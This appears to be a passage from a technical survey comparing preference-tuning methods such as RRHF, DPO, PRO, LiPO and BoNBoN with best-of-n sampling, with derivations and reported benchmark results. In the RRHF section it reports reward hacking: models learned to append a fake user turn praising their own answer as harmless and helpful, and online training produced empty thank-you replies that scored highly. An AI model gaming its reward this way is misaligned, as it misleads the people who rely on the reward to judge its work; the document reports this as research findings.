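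All these differences are small. The gap between untrained Alpaca and the best RRHF model is 0.22 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a judge would prefer the RRHF answer about 55% of the time. Human judges found RRHF and PPO practically equal. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, lost 25 and tied 48. RRHF did better against the dataset's preferred responses, with 59 wins and 11 losses.

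Most of RRHF's improvement over the original Alpaca model depended on the ranking loss. With ordinary beam search, RRHF raised the average reward by 0.15 points, to −1.03. Without the ranking loss, fine-tuning on the winner alone raised it by only 0.04 points, to −1.14. The ranking loss also made the model better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its own scores matched the dataset's preference 62% of the time, up from 45% before training.

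Later experiments found less benefit from the ranking loss. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared RRHF with fine-tuning on the top-scored response, with three responses per prompt. Fine-tuning alone had the higher average reward, 57.7 against 55.4 on a 100-point scale when Alpaca supplied the third response, and 63.8 against 63.1 when ChatGPT did. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) varied the weight of the ranking loss on difficult arithmetic problems, and the best weight improved single-attempt accuracy by only 1.1% over no ranking loss. Most of RRHF's performance there came from imitating the response a judge ranked first.

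### Is RRHF a best-of-n learner?

Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a "best-of-n learner" because the trained model's average reward is close to the average reward of the best response to each training prompt. For Alpaca with diverse beam search, the trained model averaged −1.02 in one of three runs, and the best responses averaged −0.95. Across ten combinations of starting model and response source, the two averages differed by at most 0.08.

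The match is less impressive given the starting point. Before RRHF training, Alpaca already scored −1.18, only 0.23 points below the average maximum, and RRHF closed about 70% of that gap. That percentage is within the range RAFT achieved, but RAFT's absolute gap was far larger because the best of 32 samples was much better than a typical one.

The difference also grew when Yuan and colleagues repeated the process, each time sampling from the model they had just trained.

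| Round | Average of all training responses | Average of the best response per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| 2 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

By the third round, the trained model scored 0.29 points below the average maximum. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to cheating phrases. Some models learned to continue past the end of their answer, adding a question about whether the response was harmless and helpful and a user reply saying that it was. The reward model gave such text high scores. The researchers cut off everything after the model's first turn in testing but not in training, so the phrases raised the training maxima but not the test rewards. Without the cut, they say, test rewards stayed close to the maxima. They don't report those rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains. If the explanation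 is right, the model did learn to match the best of its samples, but by the third round much of the apparent gain in those samples came from the cheating phrases.

The paper's formula for the claim is also wrong. Its equation (7) sets the trained model's expected reward equal to

maxᵢ E[R(x, yᵢ)], with yᵢ drawn from source i

The maximum in Equation (7) is outside the expectation, so the equation gives the average reward of the best single source. The researchers measured E[maxᵢ R(x, yᵢ)], the average reward of the best response to each prompt, which is at least as large and usually larger. In one of their experiments, all four training responses came from Alpaca, and their average reward was −1.21 while the average maximum was −1.02. Under Equation (7), the trained model should score near −1.21, but it scored −1.08. The researchers also contradict the equation in the next sentence, where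 they write that the trained model's expected reward exceeds that of every source.

Even with the right formula, equal average rewards would not show that RRHF produces the best-of-n distribution, because many distributions have the same average. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence from the starting model or how the trained model's answers were spread over reward quantiles. The loss also gives a reason to expect a difference. If all the responses came from the reference model, the fine-tuning term alone would lead toward the best-of-n distribution, but adding the ranking term would generally shift the optimum away from it.

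RRHF can also use responses from models other than the reference model. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Alpaca on answers from ChatGPT, an older OpenAI model, LLaMA and Alpaca itself, with ChatGPT as the judge. The resulting model, Wombat, outscored Alpaca by 616 to 567 on 80 test questions but lost to ChatGPT by 669 to 548. In this setup, the top-ranked answer may come from a stronger model, so training on it is partly distillation from that model rather than an approximation of best-of-n.

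### Sampling during training

In the main experiments, the pool of responses was fixed before training, which limited how far training could raise the reward. Yuan and colleagues also tested an online variant that took new samples from the model every 32 training steps. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, about 1.5 points above Alpaca without RRHF training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that size implies that people would prefer the new answers 82% of the time, but the answers were friendly and empty, mostly thanking the user and offering more help.

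Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from about 15 to 64, which was a warning sign. In a smaller test on completing film reviews, perplexity did not change, even though the online model earned a near-perfect positivity score of 0.99 by adding the same recommendation to review after review.

Subtracting a small KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does, largely solved the problem in the dialogue experiment. The average reward was then −0.86, better than with either PPO or offline RRHF, and perplexity was about 20. But the penalty requires a reference model in memory and another setting to tune, and online training took about 30 hours instead of four to six, all of which RRHF was meant to avoid.

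### From pairs to longer lists

RRHF's hinge loss stops acting on a pair once the better response scores even slightly higher. *SimPO* (2024) kept the length-normalized score but used a logistic loss with a required margin. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a win rate of 31.3% after RRHF, 40.3% after DPO and 44.7% after SimPO. The training data had only two responses per prompt, so this comparison did not test RRHF on full lists. Removing the margin from SimPO lowered a Mistral model's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%, and removing the length normalization lowered it to 11.9%.

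RRHF also treats a list as a set of separate pairs. Preference ranking optimization (PRO), the method that Song and colleagues introduced, instead applies the Plackett-Luce model to the whole list. With responses numbered from best to worst, its ranking loss is

−Σₖ log [exp(pₖ) / Σᵢ≥ₖ exp(pᵢ)], for k from 1 to n − 1

The first term compares the best response with all the others, the second compares the runner-up with those below it, and so on. PRO also adds a fine-tuning term for the best response. In the ice example, the ranking loss starts at 1.91. After A's average rises to −1.1, RRHF's ranking loss is zero but PRO's is still 1.57, so PRO keeps pushing the scores apart.

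With two responses per prompt, PRO had an average reward of 55.4, against 52.8 for DPO and 52.3 for RRHF. Adding a ChatGPT response to each list raised PRO to 68.0, DPO to 64.1 and RRHF to 63.1. When the extra response came from Alpaca, DPO did slightly better than PRO. Removing every term of PRO's loss except the one comparing the top response with the rest lowered its reward by only 0.2 points with ChatGPT's responses and 0.6 with Alpaca's, so that comparison provided most of the benefit. Longer lists, of up to five responses, generally helped more when the added responses were good or varied.

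In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) argued that using only the order of responses discards too much information about their rewards. Rewards of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order hardly matters in the second list. Their method, LiPO-λ, uses a logistic loss on every pair, with DPO's log-ratio to the reference model as the score. It gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward and to pairs where swapping the two responses would most affect the top of the model's current ranking. If the top two responses hold the same positions in the model's ranking in both cases, their pair gets nearly 60 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

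Liu and colleagues tested these losses with eight responses per prompt. On dialogue, a language model judge preferred LiPO-λ's answers to the reference answers 47.9% of the time, against 44.8% for DPO on all pairs and 43.3% for the Plackett-Luce loss. On summarization, LiPO-λ's advantage was only about one point, but human judges chose its summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. LiPO-λ was also the only method that kept improving reliably as lists grew longer. The Plackett-Luce loss did no better than pairwise DPO on the same lists, so a listwise loss isn't automatically an improvement.

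*Beyond Pairs* (2026) replaces the ranked list with a graph of which responses beat which, and reports better results than pairwise and listwise methods on mathematics and programming. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on ranked lists of five responses, and two versions of their loss outperformed the Plackett-Luce form of DPO.

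Their theory also allows a direct comparison with best-of-n. If the ranked responses come from the reference model, the optimum of their loss reweights that model by a nondecreasing function of the reward quantile Q, as best-of-n does. For lists of two, one of the two successful versions gives the weight [Q/(1 − Q)]^(1/β), which grows without limit as Q approaches 1, while the best-of-n weight never exceeds n.

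## Direct preference optimization against best-of-128 (2023)

LiPO-λ scores a response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. This score comes from DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by taking the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the exponential tilt, and solving for the reward. This gave them a ranking loss on preference pairs that needs no sampling during training. In their dialogue experiment, a single answer from a DPO model did at least as well as the best of 128 answers from the model it started from.

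### From the exponential tilt to a loss on pairs

The derivation takes four steps. The formulas again omit the prompt x, which is fixed.

1. Write the exponential tilt with its normalizer: π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response. For any model π, the RLHF objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilt is the only optimum.
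2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.
3. Substitute this into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the gap between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, so β·log Z cancels.
4. Put the model in training, π, in place of π*, and minimize the negative log-probability of the preferences in the data:

L_DPO = −log σ(β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

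The method is practical because Z, which nobody can compute for a language model, cancels. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They proved that the substitution loses no generality, because any reward function differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt, and such constants affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

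Suppose answer A from the ice example is preferred to answer C, and the reference model gives them total log-probabilities of −27.2 and −8.4. Before training, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises A's log-probability to −21.2 and lowers C's to −12.4, then with β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, and the loss falls to 0.31.

### How the gradient weights each pair

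For one pair, with r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)]

Gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) scales each step and is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer would be preferred. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the example it falls to 0.27 after training, and it would have been 0.73 if the implicit rewards had been one point apart in the wrong order. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that its implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

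Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without this factor. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the rejected answer's indefinitely. On summarization, the trained model mostly repeated the word "when", and they left the method out of their main comparisons.

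### What DPO aims for

DPO's ideal target is the exponential tilt, which would generally differ from the best-of-n distribution even if both methods worked perfectly. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the tilt at the DPO experiments' default β of 0.1 is 50 nats from the reference model. Best-of-128 is at most 3.86 nats away, a distance the tilt would match at a β of about 0.36. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal, so how far a DPO model has moved can't be inferred from β alone. Even with the same win rate, a DPO model and best-of-128 could produce quite different answers.

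Real training may also fail to reach the tilt, because the labels have to reflect how often people prefer each answer and most datasets have only one label per pair. If a pair's label never varies, its loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines the case where this matters most, in which the RLHF optimum still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. In the ice example, A and C have rewards of 1.9 and 0.3, so the tilt at β = 0.1 moves their log-odds by 16 nats in A's favour. The reference model favours C by 18.8 nats, so the ideal model would still be about 16 times as likely to write C as A. DPO stops at that point if A wins 83% of the comparisons in the data, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, but goes past it if A wins them all.

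The data also have to cover the answers the trained model might give. *Preference learning made easy* constructs a counterexample with a good answer, a slightly worse one, and a terrible one that the reference model never gives. The dataset contains only the first two. Suppose the reference model gives these two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.61 because the good answer has become more likely relative to the slightly worse one. But the model now gives the terrible answer 90% of the time. Best-of-n can't fail this way, since it only returns answers that the reference model wrote.

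The third condition is that the model can represent the tilt. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a toy model with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a single parameter that can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability, 0.21. The average reward was 0.895, below the 1.0 that equal probabilities would give. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best answer's probability was 0.48. Best-of-4 sampling from equal probabilities would return the best answer 80% of the time if the reward model ranked the three correctly.

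### The best-of-128 experiment

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, as RAFT and RRHF did. It has about 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected answer. There was no standard fine-tuned model for this task, so they fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers. DPO training started from this reference model, and best-of-n sampled from it. The reward model that ranked the samples was trained on the same preference dataset.

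The test used single questions from held-out conversations. GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's preferred answer, in random order, and picked the more helpful one. The researchers tried N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128, and the win rate levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples. Some levelling off is normal because, even by the reward model's own ranking, going from 64 to 128 samples adds less than a point of win rate against the reference model. Errors in the reward model can also make the win rate level off.

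With each method at its best sampling temperature, DPO matched or beat best-of-128. The paper plots the win rates but doesn't give the numbers. Among the methods that generate one answer per prompt, only DPO beat the dataset's preferred answers.

Best-of-128 also stood in for PPO. A public PPO model for the same dataset did no better than the original Pythia-2.8B with any prompt or temperature the researchers tried. They therefore treated best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", citing their summarization results and the fact that both methods optimize the same reward. This argument is loose, because best-of-64 improved the answers much more than PPO did in WebGPT, so best-of-128 may well be a stronger baseline than PPO. The dialogue experiment is good evidence about DPO and best-of-n, but it doesn't directly compare DPO with a well-trained PPO model.

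GPT-4's judgements also need some caution. GPT-4 was asked only about helpfulness, while the dataset's labels also cover harmlessness. In one published example, a user wanted help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The dataset's preferred answer asked what the user wanted to write about. DPO's answer called African Americans "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States", listed the civil rights movement among the movement's own results, and kept offering to write the essay until it reached the length limit. GPT-4 chose DPO's answer because it was more detailed. GPT-4 judged best-of-128 in the same way, so a preference for detail distorts the comparison only if one method adds more detail than the other.

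### Summaries and the choice of judge

The summarization experiment started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and used preference data from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. At temperature zero, PPO's best setting, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. Best-of-n's highest win rate was also lower than DPO's. DPO was less sensitive to temperature than PPO, which could do as badly as the original GPT-J at high temperatures.

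The comparison with best-of-n uses each method's highest win rate at any temperature, which is reasonable for choosing a method to deploy. It doesn't compare the two response distributions, because the temperatures can differ. DPO reached its 61% win rate at temperature zero, where best-of-n gains nothing over a single sample.

A four-point gap is also smaller than the effect of rewording the question to the judge. In a direct comparison with PPO at temperature zero, DPO at temperature 0.25 won 47% of the time when GPT-4 was asked only to choose the better summary, and 54% when it was also asked to consider conciseness. Human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to people's. With this wording, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, and people agreed with one another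 on 65%.

The researchers also tested both models on news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, again at temperature zero. This test did not include best-of-n. In another experiment, the researchers measured KL divergence directly across 22 training runs on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. This experiment also left out best-of-n, though it would have been the natural place to compare it with DPO, since best-of-n's KL divergence is easy to estimate.

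The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that, for models of up to 6 billion parameters and with GPT-4 as the judge, training on preference pairs could match or beat using a reward model trained on similar data to select from many samples. A better reward model might have raised best-of-128's win rate without changing DPO's, and different questions or judges might have changed which method did better.

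### Whether preference-tuned models rank answers correctly

A model can win comparisons without having learned the rankings in its training data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs for which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They calculated it using both the probability of the whole response and a length-normalized version, as in RRHF.

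This test differs from checking whether the implicit rewards are in the right order. In the ice example, A's implicit reward after training is one point above C's, but the model is still about 6,600 times as likely to write C as A. Chen and colleagues consider the probabilities more important in practice, because the model generates answers according to its own probabilities, not their ratio to the reference model's.

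They also calculated the accuracy that a perfectly trained DPO or RLHF model would have. If a share α of raters prefers y_w to y_l, the ideal model's odds of y_w against y_l are the reference model's odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). When three of four raters prefer y_w and β = 0.1, this raises the log-odds by 11 nats, which isn't always enough to reverse the reference model's ordering. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes for each pair. The ideal figures are medians over five values of β between 0.01 and 10.

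| Model | Length-normalized accuracy | Ideal | Whole-response accuracy | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of these ideals. Accuracy was also below 60% on most other common datasets, although it reached about 95% on one set of synthetic instructions. DPO hardly changed accuracy. On held-out pairs from the Anthropic dataset, Zephyr's length-normalized accuracy was 49.5% before DPO and 50.9% after. On UltraFeedback, where a correct ranking means putting four answers in the right order, it rose from 2.7% to 3.5%, still below the 4.2% expected from guessing.

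Length partly explains the poor whole-response figures. People usually prefer longer answers, but a longer answer has a lower total probability, so even a good model can score below 50%. The length-normalized figures avoid this problem, but nobody has a clear way to sample from length-normalized probabilities. Training directly on length-normalized probabilities can still raise the accuracy, as RRHF's loss did for Alpaca. The ideal figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since they are based on using a handful of votes as the true preference rate. When every rater agreed, Chen and colleagues set the odds at about 1,000 to 1, which at β = 0.1 is enough to overcome a gap of 69 nats.

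### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

DPO's loss measures change from the reference model, so it can improve a great deal while the wrong answer remains more likely. Chen and colleagues made this exact. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at or below −log σ(βc). The gradient's weight has by then fallen to σ(−βc). With β = 0.1:

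| Reference model's lead for the rejected answer (nats) | Loss needed to reverse the ranking | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however badly the reference model ranks it. The weight shrinks as the implicit reward improves, and for a pair with a large c, it is almost zero before the ranking changes.

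To see how often rankings changed in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Anthropic dataset, using three random seeds for each. For Pythia, they followed 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Accuracy improved substantially only much later, well into overfitting. Until then, DPO mainly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order. The pairs hardest to correct tended to be much longer than the easy ones.

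This result doesn't prove that DPO failed to learn the best-of-128 distribution, even though the best-of-128 experiment uses the same Pythia model and dataset. Best-of-128 changes the log-odds of two answers by 127 times the logarithm of the ratio of their reward quantiles. For answers at the 75% and 50% quantiles, that is 51 nats, enough to reverse most rankings. But the dataset's answers came from much larger models and may score near the top of Pythia's range. At the 99% and 97% quantiles, the change is only 2.6 nats, so best-of-128 might not reverse many of these rankings either.

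Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a better reference model or repeating DPO with fresh samples from the current model. Since DPO can't correct wrongly ranked pairs anyway, *FocalPO* (2025) reverses DPO's weighting and emphasizes pairs the model already ranks correctly. It also observes that SimPO's margin has a related effect, because it reduces the emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

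DPO can improve a model's answers even when its ranking accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia-2.8B model during DPO training and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the reference model's on 500 training prompts. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The researchers suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing ability learned in pretraining.

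A second experiment varied how strongly the reference model influenced the loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 2. In ordinary DPO, the factor is 1. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction only when the factor was at least 1.25.

These results fit what the two measures test. Ranking accuracy tests how the model ranks two given texts, which it would almost never write word for word, while win rate tests what it does write. DPO could therefore match best-of-128 on win rate with a ranking accuracy close to chance, and a model that ranks every training pair correctly might still write badly. The experiments used only one preference dataset, so the measures might diverge at a different point on others.

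### Comparisons on newer models

In *DiffPO*, Chen, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with baselines that included DPO and best-of-n. They used n = 4 and tested two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten.

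| Model | Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | None | 20.8% | 22.1% | 6.21 |
| Fine-tuned only | DPO | 36.8% | 29.8% | 6.59 |
| Fine-tuned only | Best-of-4 | 32.3% | 35.1% | 6.79 |
| Instruct | None | 42.1% | 36.8% | 6.78 |
| Instruct | DPO | 53.6% | 47.2% | 6.90 |
| Instruct | Best-of-4 | 49.9% | 45.1% | 6.89 |

For the fine-tuned model, DPO had the higher raw win rate, but best-of-4 was about five points ahead after correction for length, so some of DPO's raw advantage evidently came from longer answers. For the Instruct model, DPO was slightly ahead on both win rates. Four samples were thus roughly enough to match DPO, whereas the 2023 dialogue experiment needed many more. This may be partly because best-of-4 used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, while the 2023 baseline used one trained only on the task's own preference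 data. The models, the prompts and the limit of 256 tokens per answer also make the two experiments hard to compare, and best-of-128 with ArmoRM might have done considerably better than best-of-4.

How much DPO improves a model depends heavily on the starting model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen and Gemma instruction models using the Anthropic dataset. Excluding ties, the trained models won 46.9% and 47.1% of comparisons with the originals, showing no detectable improvement. With supervised fine-tuning first, the figures rose to 82.0% and 54.2%, but fine-tuning alone had already reached 79.0% and 50.1%. Rafailov and colleagues also fine-tuned their dialogue model before DPO. This doesn't bias their comparison, since best-of-128 sampled from the same fine-tuned model, but DPO may not produce the same gain on a model that has already had extensive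 training.

Developers of open models still use DPO, but not always on the model's own samples. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training on pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. This improved performance in mathematics and programming, and the DPO model was a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than the supervised fine-tuned model. The model learns from such pairs how a strong model's answers differ from a weak model's, whereas best-of-n selects among one model's own samples.

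Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, stayed closer to best-of-n. They drew five answers per prompt from a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, scored them with a reward model, and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst of each five. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.1% to 50.4%. Their own method leaves the weights unchanged and has the model revise its answers after comparing its best and worst attempts. With the same reward model and 15 answers in total, this method reached 69.7%. GPT-4 preferred its answers to best-of-30 answers 65.2% of the time and to best-of-60 answers 57.5% of the time. The researchers didn't compare DPO with best-of-n directly, and we can't rank the two from their separate results against the revision method.

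## Fine-tuning on the best and worst of n samples (BoNBoN, 2024)

A batch of n scored samples contains more information than its best sample alone. Many developers therefore run DPO on the best and worst sample of each batch, but DPO does not specifically train the model toward the best-of-n distribution. Gui and colleagues derived a loss for the same pairs that does, having shown that this distribution has nearly the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence. Their method, BoNBoN, adds two losses together because each can correct a weakness in the other.

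### Two losses and their sum

The first loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, as in RAFT:

L_best = −log π(y_best)

Supervised fine-tuning on the best samples has the best-of-n distribution as its optimum, but it learns slowly. Best-of-8 sampling raises the log-probability of a selected answer by only 1.2 nats on average, while the log-probabilities of whole answers can differ by tens of nats for reasons unrelated to quality. In the experiments, training with this loss alone improved only marginally on the reference model. That model may also have been undertrained. The paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its models, whereas Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for supervised fine-tuning and kept rates near 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO.

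The second loss compares the winner with the loser. It uses the change in their log-ratio since the start of training:

h = log(π(y_best)/π_ref(y_best)) − log(π(y_worst)/π_ref(y_worst))

L_pair = (h − Gₙ)²

This squared loss comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. It penalizes h for being above or below a target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. In ordinary IPO the developer sets the target through β, but BoNBoN uses the average value of h under the best-of-n distribution, so the target depends only on n.

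The model learns much faster with the pair loss, but this loss can reach zero even when the best answer becomes less likely. With n = 8, the loss targets a gap of about 18 nats between the best and worst answers' changes in log-probability, so it is zero if the best answer becomes 10 nats less likely and the worst 28 nats less likely. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones.

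DPO has the same loophole. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the shape of the logarithm. As the rejected answer's probability shrinks, a small further reduction changes its logarithm a great deal, so the rejected answer can dominate training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points to similarities between answers as another cause. One gradient step on a single pair made both the preferred answer and an answer with a similar meaning more likely. But after one step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely, apparently because updates for some answers also affected similar ones.

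BoNBoN closes the loophole by adding the two losses:

L = α · L_best + (1 − α) · L_pair

The pair loss doesn't change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, so only the likelihood term penalizes such a fall. Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005, which they say makes the two terms contribute about equally.

### Deriving the target gap

The target Gₙ follows from the best-of-n density in four steps, assuming as before that no single response has a substantial probability.

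1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n · Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹. Under the best-of-n distribution, then, h = (n − 1) · (log Q(y_best) − log Q(y_worst)).
2. The quantiles of the n samples are independent uniform numbers. The negative logarithm of a uniform number follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the best sample corresponds to the smallest of n exponential numbers and the worst to the largest.
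3. Exponential numbers behave like the lifetimes of n light bulbs. The first bulb fails after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on. The average of the largest number is therefore the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.
4. Subtracting the smallest from the largest removes the 1/n term and leaves H(n − 1), so

Gₙ = (n − 1) · H(n − 1)

The same averages show how much of the gap comes from raising the best answer and how much from lowering the worst.

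| n | Rise of the best answer (nats) | Fall of the worst answer (nats) | Target gap Gₙ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 122.3 | 124.8 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 685.2 | 689.0 |

The best answer's log-probability has to rise by the KL divergence of best-of-n, which grows slowly with n. The worst answer's has to fall by an amount that grows faster than n. At n = 128, a 100-token answer would have to lose about 685 nats, or almost 7 per token, which makes each token nearly 1,000 times less likely on average. The last 635 nats don't affect what users see, because an answer that has lost 50 nats will practically never appear again.

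Training directly on the best and worst of 128 is therefore unattractive. The squared error starts at about 475,000, compared with 329 for n = 8, and almost all of it comes from answers the model would rarely give. A 1% error in the gap would be 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-128 raises the log-probability of its winners. Gui and colleagues trained only with n = 8.

The pair loss also matches the best-of-n distribution only on average. Under best-of-8, h varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8.6 nats, but the loss pushes h towards 18.2 for every pair. Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as the optimum of both losses, but this is exactly true only of the likelihood term. For n = 2, the pair loss is minimized by a different distribution, which weights each response by exp(2Q(y)). This distribution has an average loss of 1/3, compared with 1 for best-of-2, but its win rate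 is similar, at 65.7% compared with 66.7%.

The mismatch has a different form at larger n. The pair loss treats the top and bottom of the range symmetrically, so at its optimum the log-weight rises as much from the 1% quantile to the median as from the median to the 99% quantile. In the true best-of-8 distribution, those rises are 27.4 and 4.8 nats. Real training runs stop well before either optimum, so the experiments are a better guide to how much the mismatch matters.

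### Results on dialogue and summaries

Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on the same two tasks as the DPO experiments, dialogue and summarization. For each task they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers to make a reference model, then drew eight answers per prompt. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to pick the best and worst. To save computation they kept only dialogues with answers under 500 characters, which left about 107,000 for training. Each training run took around three hours on six GPUs.

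The baselines were DPO and IPO, each at several values of β. The researchers trained each method both on the datasets' original pairs and on the same best and worst samples that BoNBoN used. They plotted each model's win rate over the reference model alongside two measures of unwanted change, estimated KL divergence and average response length.

BoNBoN had a better trade-off than any baseline on both tasks and came closest to best-of-8. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only at values of β that changed the model much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of its answers. The paper reports most results as plots, but it gives win rates of around 85% for the models whose answers it compares, against a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8.

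Estimated KL divergence did not capture much of this change, as models with similar estimates could differ greatly in answer length. Any comparison of training methods that relies on KL divergence alone therefore calls for caution. Best-of-8 used the same reward model and hardly changed the length, so the reward model can't explain the doubling, and the training losses are the more likely cause.

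BoNBoN also needed little tuning. Gui and colleagues tried targets five times larger and five times smaller than the theoretical one, and got either a much lower win rate or a much larger change in length. They also found that training on the best and worst of the model's own samples worked substantially better than training on the original datasets, even though the model was weak.

All of these win rates come from the reward model that selected the training samples. The same model relabelled the original pairs for the baselines, so every method was trained and evaluated with the same reward. This isolates how well each loss optimizes a given reward. But the setup excludes reward error, and the experiment can't show whether people would prefer BoNBoN's answers. The published samples suggest that a model can have a high win rate and still make basic factual errors. When asked whether the world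 is flat or round, the BoNBoN model generated an answer saying that it "is flat to a great extent", then added that scientists no longer accept this. The answer from the DPO model trained on best and worst samples described the Earth as "slightly hollow".

Length is still a concern, and developers also deal with it by filtering the data. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a family of Japanese language models by drawing four answers per prompt, having a 120-billion-parameter model score them from 1 to 10, and running DPO on the best and worst. The developers dropped every pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

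### Why more samples can make worse pairs

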